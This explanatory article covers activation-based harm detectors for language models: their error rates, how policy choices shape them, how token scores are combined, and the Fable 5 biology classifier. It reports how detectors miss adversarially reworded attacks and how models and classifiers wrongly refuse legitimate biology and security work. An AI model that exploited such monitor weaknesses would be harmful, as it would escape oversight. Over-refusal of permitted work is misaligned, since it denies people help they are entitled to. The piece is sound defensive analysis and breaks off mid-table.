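# False positives and false negatives in detectors that read a language model's internal activations for harm

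## What representation-level harm detectors read and how they err

A representation-level harm detector is a classifier that judges whether a request to a language model, or the model's reply, is harmful. It uses the numbers the model computes internally rather than the text alone. Developers run these detectors alongside deployed models to stop misuse such as getting help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also uses access controls, offline monitoring and safety training of the model itself. Like any classifier, a harm detector blocks some legitimate uses and lets some harmful ones through, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

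### From text to a score

Software first cuts a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to a token's vector, one from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a small neural network (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*). A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. In the four base models studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), an activation holds between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. A 200-token request to a model with 80 layers produces 16,000 activations. Because attention carries information forward, the activation at the last token can reflect the whole request.

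A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained on a model's activations. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what the middle layers of a network contribute. Safety researchers later used probes to detect harm.

Take the request "How can I kill a Python process?", an ordinary programming question. Suppose that its activation at some middle layer held three numbers instead of several thousand: 2, −1 and 0.5. The probe has one weight for each number, say 1, 0.5 and −2, and an offset of −1.5. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up gives 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the offset brings the total to −1. A function called the sigmoid then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. In symbols, with x for the activation, w for the weights and b for the offset:

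score = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of −1 gives a score of 0.27. If the developer has set the threshold at 0.5, the detector lets the request through. Now suppose "How can I kill a person?" produces the activation 3, 1 and 0.5. The weighted sum is 2.5, and the total after the offset is 1. This gives a score of 0.73, so the detector flags the request.

To train the probe, a developer collects labelled requests, records the model's activations for each, and uses an optimisation routine to adjust the weights until harmful requests tend to score high and harmless ones low. Tsatsos used 450 requests, which is few for machine learning. The probe measures how far an activation lies along one direction, so changes at right angles to that direction don't affect the score. Nothing in the formula refers to harm, so the weights can reflect whatever separated the two classes in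 the training data, such as topic, tone or a few alarming words.

Probe architectures differ in how they combine the activations or scores from a request's many tokens. A combined score of 0.73 does not mean a 73% chance of harm unless someone has checked the probe's scores against outcomes.

### Why developers read activations

The main advantage of these detectors is that they need little extra computation. The model already computes its activations to answer, and they are normally "used, then discarded" (Anthropic, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using Google's open Gemma 3 models. A linear probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A 4-billion-parameter text classifier, which is a separate model that judges the words, needs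 about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues), puts a simple probe at roughly 0.1% of the guarded model's own computation and separate classifiers built on smaller models at 0.6% to 25%, depending on their size. The probe's figure is illustrative because Anthropic keeps the architecture confidential.

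Developers also hope that activations carry information that the wording doesn't show, but the evidence is mixed. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a public set of harmless and harmful requests that share the same alarming words, and compared them with a classifier that had only the text. On held-out XSTest requests, the probes ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 88% to 93% of the time, compared with 73% for the text classifier. On requests from a different source, the figures were 67% to 84% for the probes and 64% for the text classifier, so the advantage nearly vanished for one of the four models. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues offer some support, having found that on testers' attempts to get past Claude's safeguards, a probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Detectors that err on different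 cases can catch some of each other's errors, even if neither is better alone.

### Request, reply, exchange and refusal

A request detector scores the user's words before the model writes anything, so a flag can prevent the answer. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), developed at Google DeepMind, work this way. A reply detector scores the answer while the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Some replies are hard to judge alone. "Yes, double the amount" may be cooking advice or harmful advice, depending on the question. An exchange detector therefore scores the request and reply together.

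Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built probes that score the exchange again at each new token of the reply. These probes are harder to train than a request detector because the training labels apply to the whole exchange, while the harm may appear only near the end. The probe should give low scores until the harm appears and high scores afterwards. Every token is also another chance for a false alarm, so the researchers average the scores over neighbouring tokens to prevent a single spike from blocking a conversation.

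All of these differ from a refusal, which is the model's own reply declining a request. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a detector is a separate component. It can block an answer the model was about to give, and the model may still refuse a request that the detector passes.

The two can still draw on the same internal signals. Zhao and colleagues examined activations in three open chat models at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the fixed formatting that follows it, just before the reply. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer were closer to those for refused harmful requests than to those for harmless ones. Just before the reply, activations clustered instead by whether the model would refuse. On this account, a model can answer a request that its activations represent as harmful, and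 a detector that reads the end of the request could catch it. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, called Latent Guard.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared harm detectors with the refusals of 15 models on reworded requests. The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless requests and 32% of the harmful ones. Because a detector's error rates depend on its threshold, the researchers set each detector to flag exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused. Latent Guard then caught 23% of harmful requests when it read the end of the request, fewer than the model refused. It caught 44% when it read the point just before the reply, but its score there largely followed the model's own decision to refuse. Some of the gain also came from the way the study counted refusals, which was to search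 replies for stock phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. A score that follows the model's decision to refuse adds least on harmful requests that the model is willing to answer, which is where a developer most needs a detector.

### The four outcomes and the rates built on them

Suppose that 1,000 exchanges pass through a detector and that someone has established which of them are harmful.

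| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchange | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless exchange | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the detector flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful exchanges that it misses, 20 of 100, or 20%. The base rate is the share of all exchanges that are harmful, 10%. The flag rate is the share of all exchanges that the detector flags, 125 of 1,000, or 12.5%. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, 80 of 125, or 64%.

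These rates have different denominators, and confusing them is easy. A false positive rate of 5% sounds small, yet 36% of the flags in the table fall on harmless exchanges, and that proportion grows as harm becomes rarer even if the detector stays the same. The flag rate ties the others together:

flag rate = base rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

With the figures above, 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125.

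Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for their final system, a probe backed by a text classifier, over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Their paper counts flags as a share of all queries. Anthropic's summary for general readers instead gives the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, which would make it a false positive rate. This error matters little for false positives, because they cannot outnumber the flags. If harmful queries are rare, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 0.05%. The flag rate cannot be used to estimate false negatives, because a detector that flagged nothing would have a flag rate of zero and miss every harmful query.

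Moving the threshold shifts errors from one column of the table to the other. Take ten exchanges with these scores:

- harmless: 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60
- harmful: 0.30, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95

| Threshold | Harmless exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.65 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

No threshold removes both kinds of error, because one harmless exchange scores 0.60 and two harmful ones score less. Only a detector that ranks the exchanges better could remove both. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ten scores make 25 pairs of one harmful and one harmless exchange, and the harmful one scores higher in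 22 of them. The AUROC is therefore 0.88, and it doesn't depend on the threshold.

AUROC is therefore not an error rate, and a detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold a developer would use. AUROC averages the detection rate over all false positive rates, including rates of 30% or 60% that no service would tolerate, and most of a detector's score can come from those rates. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations where a mistake could have serious consequences, a category close to harm but not the same. The probe they preferred had an average AUROC above 0.95 on development data. On the test data, their best probe missed 57% of the high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%.

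### Who meets the detector

Detectors rarely flag ordinary users' requests, such as those about recipes, homework or code. Tsatsos found that the probes flagged between 0% and 3% of everyday instructions at their default threshold. Kramár and colleagues report that the probe they selected to detect cyberattack requests flagged 0.7% of harmless coding requests. Because ordinary users send most of the traffic, even rates this low can mean many blocked conversations.

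Detectors more often wrongly flag experts who do legitimate work in a sensitive field. For example, a security engineer who studies malware writes requests that look much like an attacker's. Researchers use the term "hard negative" for a harmless request that closely resembles a harmful one. Kramár and colleagues' probe flagged 6.7% of short hard negatives about cybersecurity, nearly ten times its rate on coding requests. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

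Refusals follow a similar pattern. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from a competition in which students defend live computer systems. The model refused 12.2% of them outright, and was 2.72 times as likely to refuse when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". It refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening but none about log analysis, where such words are scarce. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the actions its cyber classifiers block are routine in professional security testing. The company's help page on cyber safeguards describes a verification programme that reduces blocking for qualifying security professionals.

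Adaptive users change their requests after being blocked. Some are honest experts trying to get an answer, so rewording doesn't prove bad intent. Others want the harmful answer and learn from each block where the detector's boundary lies. Anthropic (2026) writes in its September threat intelligence report that persistent actors "continuously test our safeguards". A false negative rate measured on plainly worded requests will understate how often such people get past the detector. Kramár and colleagues' probe missed 8.6% of short attack requests that cybersecurity experts had selected and labelled. At the same threshold, it missed 42.5% of harmful requests that an automated system had altered to evade detection.

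## Deciding what to block when legitimate and harmful requests look alike

To count false positives and false negatives, someone must first decide which exchanges a detector should flag. Developers write that decision down as a policy, a set of rules for what to block and what to allow. A detector whose weights and threshold stay the same can have a low false positive rate under one policy and a high one under another.

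A small test of Claude Fable 5 illustrates this. Anthropic released the model in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked most requests about biology and chemistry. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, anonymous testers gave it 120 multiple-choice exam questions from the public MMLU collection, 15 in each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. The testers regarded every question as harmless, so they counted all 43 blocks as false positives, a rate of 36%. If the rule were to block everything in biology, chemistry and medicine, all 43 blocks would be correct, and the errors would be the 17 questions in those subjects that got through.

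| Policy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Block only requests that could help someone build a weapon | 43 of 120 (36%) | None possible, as the test had no harmful questions |
| Block everything in biology, chemistry and medicine | 0 of 60 (0%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |

Anthropic's rule at launch was closer to the wide policy. The test covered one configuration at one point in time, with only 15 questions per subject. A gap as large as the one between high-school biology and virology would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence that the classifier was stricter on high-school biology.

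Writing a good policy is hard in biology and cybersecurity because much of the work is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can help or harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two medical examples: makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In cybersecurity, defenders search programs for the same flaws that attackers exploit so that they can repair them.

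### Three causes of a wrongly blocked request

Suppose a detector blocks a nursing student who asks how a virus enters a cell. To find the cause, the developer can start by reading the policy. If it prohibits all virology questions, the detector applied the policy correctly, and the policy is too broad. If it allows textbook questions, the developer can check how annotators labelled similar requests in the training data. If they marked textbook virology as harmful, the detector will have learned the wrong boundary. If the policy and the labels are both right, the detector misclassified the request, perhaps because the word "virus" appeared mostly in harmful training examples.

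Each of these problems needs a different fix. A more accurate detector doesn't fix a policy that is too broad, and may block more students because it enforces the rules more faithfully. Wrong labels are easy to overlook because, if the same annotators label the test data, the test repeats their mistake and the measured error rate looks low. Changing what the detector reads or how it combines the scores of different tokens reduces only misreading.

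Published figures can mix these causes together. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, about a successor model released in September 2026, reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. It attributes part of the drop to a new rule that lets users find software vulnerabilities with the model but not develop exploits for them. Allowing requests that the old rule blocked would lower the count even if the detector had not improved. Anthropic does not say how much of the drop came from the new rule and how much from better detection. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the figure as roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, which would include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones.

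### A thousand identical requests

Some errors would remain even with a sensible policy, perfect labels and a detector that never misreads a request. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model exactly the same question about how a toxin damages cells. Of these, 990 are legitimate researchers and 10 mean to hurt someone. A detector that has only the request as input must treat all 1,000 alike, so it makes 990 false positives if it flags the question and 10 false negatives if it doesn't.

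Reading activations does not help separate identical requests, because they produce identical activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, and therefore identical scores. The activations may represent the topic and its dangers very well, but they contain no information about the sender beyond what the input supplied. Every detector has an AUROC of 0.5 on these requests because each harmful request ties with each harmless one. Flagging half of them at random would give about 495 false positives and 5 false negatives, which is halfway between flagging all of them and flagging none.

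The developer can still choose between those errors by comparing how much harm each does. Flagging everything does less harm only if one missed request is more than 99 times as harmful as one wrongly blocked request, because it wrongly blocks 990 requests to catch 10.

To do better, the detector needs information that differs between the senders, such as conversation history or verified identity. Suppose that 8 of the 10 harmful users and 20 of the 990 researchers had earlier sent messages that looked alarming. Suppose also that 900 of the researchers and one of the harmful users could prove where they work. These invented figures give the following errors.

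| What the detector can use | Rule | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | Flag everyone | 990 | 0 |
| Request only | Flag no one | 0 | 10 |
| Request and history | Flag if earlier messages look alarming | 20 | 2 |
| Request and identity | Flag unless verified | 90 | 1 |

A representation-level detector can take some history into account without extra machinery, because earlier messages in the same conversation are part of the model's input and affect the activations for the latest request. Messages from other conversations don't affect the activations unless the developer adds them to the input or keeps a separate record. For Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that business customers' traffic be kept for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests and partly to identify false positives. Keeping records reduces privacy, and in September the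 company let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention until it could offer storage that the customer controls.

A user's history can also count against them when they are honest. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist feared that if Fable 5's launch safeguards became standard, a past interest in biology could plausibly lead a model to refuse all of someone's queries. Specialists ask many sensitive questions, so a detector that treats a history of such questions as a warning sign would shift its errors toward the people with the best reasons to ask.

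Verification works by dividing users into groups with different base rates. In the example, harmful users make up 1% of everyone who asks, about 0.1% of verified users and about 9% of the rest. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends that developers establish the risk level of each biological AI tool, offer access in tiers and verify users' legitimacy. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives institutions a less restricted service after a review that covers areas such as biosafety and security controls. The program accepts only select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, so an independent researcher or a student at a small college may be unable to get access. Anthropic has added a programme for life scientists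 to its one for security professionals, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Verification cannot rule out misuse by someone who passes the checks.

### The Claude Fable 5 biology classifier

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had extra classifiers. In its launch post, Anthropic said that its classifiers had until then blocked only a narrow selection of queries related to biological weapons, and that it was no longer certain this was enough. It was concerned that well-resourced groups would seek help with risky research, and its models had become better at practical scientific work. For example, they had outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

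The company therefore decided to block most biology and chemistry requests and have a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer them, which it calls a fallback. In the system card, the technical document that accompanied the launch, Anthropic acknowledged that it had put robustness and coverage first to release the model sooner, and promised to work on precision afterwards. It also reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions in early data had no fallback. That figure is a poor measure of biologists' experience, because if few sessions involve biology, a classifier could block nearly every biology question and still leave 95% of sessions untouched.

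Complaints began at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that its writer triggered a fallback by asking "What is protein?", although the model answered the same question normally soon afterwards. On 12 June the US government issued an export control order, and Anthropic disabled both models. The complaints resumed when Fable 5 returned at the start of July. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected several, including one from Derya Unutmaz, a medical doctor, whose screenshot seemed to show the model refusing to list the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. A notice shown to another user described the safeguards as "intentionally broad". Such screenshots can show that these blocks happened, but not how often, because annoyed users choose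 what to post.

Anthropic announced a revision on 7 August. It said it had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate blocked content from allowed content, and had set out the harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts to comment on the changes, then produced new training data from the rewritten rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it would still generally flag harmful and dual-use research. The company expected far fewer fallbacks on questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and more help for healthcare professionals with clinical tasks.

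Anthropic wrote in its post that, in its testing, the update reduced "biology-related fallbacks by about 85%" across its products. That count includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, also wrote that blocked questions as a whole had fallen by about 85%. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, instead applied the figure only to harmless queries, reporting that the classifier now blocked 85% fewer of them.

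The two readings may have nearly the same implications for harmless queries, but they have very different ones for harmful queries. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 950 on harmless requests and 50 on harmful ones, and the update removed 850. If all 850 were harmless, false positives fell by 89% and the new classifier still caught all 50 harmful requests. If the 850 included all 50 harmful requests, false positives fell by 84% and the new classifier missed all 50. An 85% fall in fallbacks fits both cases. Anthropic published no false negative rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much the update reduced protection, if at all.

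Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their research. The company also kept what it calls a safety margin, in which the classifier blocks requests that are very likely harmless but close to the boundary. It counts these as false positives even though it blocks them on purpose. It also describes its launch policy as a deliberate choice that it knew would produce many false positives.

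Anthropic did not state in either post whether the biology classifier reads activations. It describes its safety classifiers as separate, smaller AI systems, which would fit a text classifier, but does not specify their input. Anthropic has built probe-based detectors for Claude, and Understanding AI used the company's published papers to explain how Fable's filters work, but that explanation is a reasonable guess that has not been publicly confirmed. The Fable 5 case is therefore evidence about how a developer sets and revises a policy, but not about how well activation-based detectors separate hard cases.

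### Collecting and labelling hard negatives

Changing the rules for what to block changes a trained detector's behaviour only once it is retrained on new examples that reflect those rules. The most important examples are hard negatives, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because they lie close to the boundary. A detector trained on recipes and homework as harmless and weapons requests as harmful can separate the two by topic alone. If it does, it will also flag a vaccine researcher's legitimate requests.

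Textbooks and exams supply harmless questions in sensitive fields. Specialists can write requests like those they make in a normal working week, which tend to be longer and more technical than exam questions. Developers can also have a language model generate examples from the written rules. The detector's blocked traffic is especially useful because it contains the harmless requests that this detector wrongly blocks. But it contains no false negatives, so a developer who retrains only on corrected blocks will keep loosening the detector without seeing which harmful requests it has begun to miss.

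Each example then needs a label, and dual-use requests need a labeller who knows the field. A general annotator may mark a routine laboratory question as harmful because it names a pathogen. It helps to have two specialists label the same request independently. If they disagree when the rule is clear, one of them has probably made a mistake, but if the rule can be read either way, relabelling won't fix the problem until someone clarifies the policy.

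The label should be based on the request and whatever context the detector will see, not on facts about the sender that the detector lacks. If annotators knew who had sent each of the 1,000 identical questions and labelled 990 harmless and 10 harmful, standard training would push the probe's score for that question towards 0.01, the share of harmful labels. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would pass all 1,000, so the mix of senders in the training data would determine whether the question is blocked, when the policy should determine that.

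Hard negatives also need harmful counterparts that use similar words. If a developer adds many harmless questions about snake venom and no harmful ones, the detector may learn that any mention of venom is safe. The training data should therefore pair a question about the history of captopril with a request for help poisoning someone with venom, so that the topic doesn't predict the label.

### How wide to block

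Anthropic's case for wide blocking is that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic, and that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. In its system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially raise the team's chances of success. Waiting for a more precise classifier would also have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including users with no interest in biology.

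Critics dispute the risk and object to the effects of restricting AI. The anonymous biologist writing for Cremieux accuses Anthropic of making strong claims about biological danger while showing little public evidence of competence in biology. The biologist also warns that such claims encourage heavy regulation, which could hold back AI for laboratory science and, as a result, new therapies. A Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, noted that some people were sceptical when Anthropic reported in September that it had found possible weapons-related misuse of its systems.

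Anthropic's results suggest what medicine may lose when legitimate requests are blocked. The company reported at launch that Mythos 5 had helped its protein designers speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that 9 of 14 protein targets had yielded strong candidates. These are early-stage results from the model's developer, and a strong candidate is still far from a working drug. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledged that the company's most capable model blocked life-science research tasks, so most outside scientists could not attempt the same work with it.

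When a detector blocks legitimate cybersecurity work, a defender may leave a flaw unrepaired, and an attacker may find it with another tool. Blocking can also drive customers away. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions.

Weighing the harm of answering against the harm of blocking, as with the identical requests, helps to narrow this dispute. The harm of answering includes only what the answer makes possible beyond what the person could do without it. Any school textbook explains mitochondria, so answering that question gives an attacker nothing, and blocking it has no benefit of its own. Anthropic blocked such questions because its classifier could not yet separate them reliably from dangerous ones, and that reason weakens as the classifier improves. But an answer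 about advanced molecular design may provide help that is unavailable elsewhere, and a small chance of a very large harm can outweigh many wrongly blocked researchers. Critics who doubt that the models provide such help will put that chance much lower, and the published evidence doesn't settle who is right. A more accurate detector cannot resolve the disagreement when a legitimate researcher and an attacker would send the same words, so the developer has to find out more about who is asking.

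## Choosing a detector design

Once a developer has a policy and labelled examples, they have to choose how the detector turns activations into a decision. A probe can score every token in a request, but the service has to block or answer the whole request, so the detector needs a rule for combining the token scores. This rule matters most when a request is very long and only a few words are harmful.

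### Combining token scores

Suppose a request has n tokens, and xⱼ is the activation at token j. A linear probe gives each token a pre-sigmoid score sⱼ = w·xⱼ + b. The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags any request whose combined score is above 0.

The mean probe averages the token scores:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ

A detector that averages over all the tokens in a long request produces fewer false positives, because one odd token barely changes the average. But a short harmful passage barely changes it either, so false negatives are more likely.

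An exponential moving average (EMA) is a running score in which older tokens fade. The detector uses the highest value that the running score reaches:

E₀ = 0, Eⱼ = α·sⱼ + (1 − α)·Eⱼ₋₁, score = maxⱼ Eⱼ

In an exponential moving average with α = 0.5, the newest token has a weight of one half, the token before it a quarter, and so on, which means only the last few tokens have much influence. Researchers at Anthropic proposed this average to help probes handle long prompts. They train the detector as a mean probe and apply the moving average only when it is in use.

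An attention probe learns which tokens to count. A small neural network first converts each activation xⱼ into a shorter vector yⱼ. The probe has several heads, and each head h has two learned vectors: a query qₕ, which determines how much weight a token gets, and a value vₕ, which determines how harmful the token appears:

score = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)·(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ]

An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some weight. In a very long prompt, the small weights of the harmless tokens can add up to more than the large weights of a few harmful ones.

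MultiMax, a design from Kramár and colleagues, drops the weights and keeps only the highest value that each head finds:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Harmless text cannot dilute this score, but a single misleading token can raise it, so MultiMax favours false positives.

The maximum of rolling means is a compromise. McKenzie and colleagues slid a window of fixed length along the text, averaged the scores inside it and kept the highest average. Kramár and colleagues added attention weights. For one head and a window of w tokens ending at token t:

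rₜ = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)·(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ), summing over j from t − w + 1 to t

score = maxₜ rₜ

They used windows of 10 tokens and 10 heads by default.

The rules can be compared on a request of 100,000 tokens in which 10 consecutive tokens are harmful and score +4 each, while all the others score −2. In a request of only 20 tokens, the same 10 harmful tokens would produce a mean of +1 and a flag. In the long request, the mean is (10 × 4 − 99,990 × 2) / 100,000 = −1.9994. A harmless request of that length would have a mean of −2, so no practical threshold could separate the two. The harmful request's maximum is still +4, but a harmless request of the same length would have a higher maximum if one token scored +5 by accident.

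| Rule | 10 harmful tokens at +4 | One stray token at +5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2.00, missed | −2.00, passed |
| Attention | −1.91, missed | −1.99, passed |
| EMA with α = 0.5 | +3.99, caught | +1.50, wrongly flagged |
| Maximum | +4.00, caught | +5.00, wrongly flagged |
| Maximum of rolling means, w = 10 | +4.00, caught | −1.30, passed |

The attention row assumes one head that gives the harmful and stray tokens about 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. With that weighting, the detector would catch the harmful passage in a request of 1,000 tokens, where the score would be +1.60, but not in one of 100,000. The last row uses plain averages and has the best result, partly because the window is exactly as long as the harmful passage. If only 3 tokens scored +4, the best window would average −0.2 and the detector would miss them.

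A detector that uses the maximum token score also produces more false positives as requests get longer. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless request of 1,000 tokens would have a 0.1% chance of a false positive, and one of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance. A developer who sets the threshold on short requests would not anticipate the higher rate on long ones.

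Some detectors, such as Latent Guard, read a single position near the end of the request, so they don't have to combine scores from several tokens. Studies of other classification tasks suggest that no one method is best for every task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared ways of detecting whether a text concerns environmental, social or governance matters. Reading the last token worked best for environmental content, while taking the highest score across tokens worked best for social and governance content. The highest score may have worked better there because only a few tokens carried a strong signal.

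A probe can become less accurate when its token scores are combined by a different rule from the one used in training. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probes for truthfulness and sentiment at the last token, then applied them to every token and took the highest score. AUROC fell in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 on truthfulness. A probe trained only on the last token of a text may not give sensible scores for earlier tokens.

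A detector that scores every token, unlike one that reads only the last token, also lets a developer display the scores as a heatmap over the text, as in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). The heatmap helps a reviewer see which words led to a mistaken block.

### Long prompts in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues compared these rules on requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short attack requests or short ordinary requests. They left long prompts out for most of the probes because the activations for a full set of million-token prompts do not fit in the training chips' memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as costly.

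The researchers deliberately tested the probes on data unlike the training data. The ordinary training requests came from one Google product, and the ordinary test requests were coding requests from another. The test data also included prompts far longer than the short attack requests, which had fewer than 10,000 tokens each. To make long harmless prompts, the researchers added code from public repositories to ordinary coding requests until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made long attack prompts in a similar way from harmful requests.

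For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting weights and kept the one with the lowest error on separate validation data. They used the same data to set the threshold, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. The validation data contained only short requests, so the chosen probe and threshold had to work on longer prompts without having been checked on any.

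| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe with EMA | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax, trained as an attention probe | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The results closely match the worked example. The mean linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and nearly all the long ones. The attention-trained MultiMax probe caught every long attack but flagged 357 of the 812 harmless long prompts (44%), compared with only 1.88% of short coding requests. The selected probe flagged 10 of those 812 prompts.

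In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks. These results contradict their claim that the probe's weighting makes it flag too many long prompts, and dilution explains them better.

The 43.97% figure also makes MultiMax look weaker than it is. When the researchers gave missed attacks less weight in choosing the probe and its threshold, the attention-trained MultiMax flagged only 3.82% of harmless long prompts and missed only 2.16% of long attacks, but its miss rate on short attacks rose from 8.35% to 24.13%. Under the same weights, the maximum of rolling means flagged 0.37% of harmless long prompts and missed 9.96% of long attacks, so neither design was better on both measures. Raising the threshold can correct a maximum that reacts too easily, but not the loss of signal caused by averaging.

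Some of the mean probe's poor performance may come from how the researchers trained it. On 12 public classification tasks, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while another linear model, a logistic regression from earlier research, reached 0.944. The researchers think their training settings suited larger probes. On the same tasks, where the test data resembled the training data, the plain attention probe reached 0.975 and the MultiMax variants 0.969. A developer whose users send only short requests therefore has little reason to prefer a probe that takes a maximum.

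Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data nearly eliminated its errors on them, so the attention formula itself can handle long prompts. A developer who can do this extra training may not need a special rule. One who can't, or who wants to try many versions quickly, can get similar results on long prompts with the maximum of rolling means.

An automated search also supported taking a maximum over tokens. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best, to generate about 2,500 probe designs from a plain attention probe. Both designs they selected for testing took this maximum, although the starting program did not. The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts. The search had used some long prompts to score candidates, which gave it an advantage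 over the designs made by hand. The final design's overall error was statistically indistinguishable from that of the maximum of rolling means.

Inputs other than long code also cause false positives. The researchers also tested the probes on hard negatives, which are harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones. Cybersecurity experts selected the short ones, which included questions about how past breaches happened and requests to check code for weaknesses. The others were artificial conversations about security that resembled a gradual attack but never became malicious.

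| Detector | Short hard negatives flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
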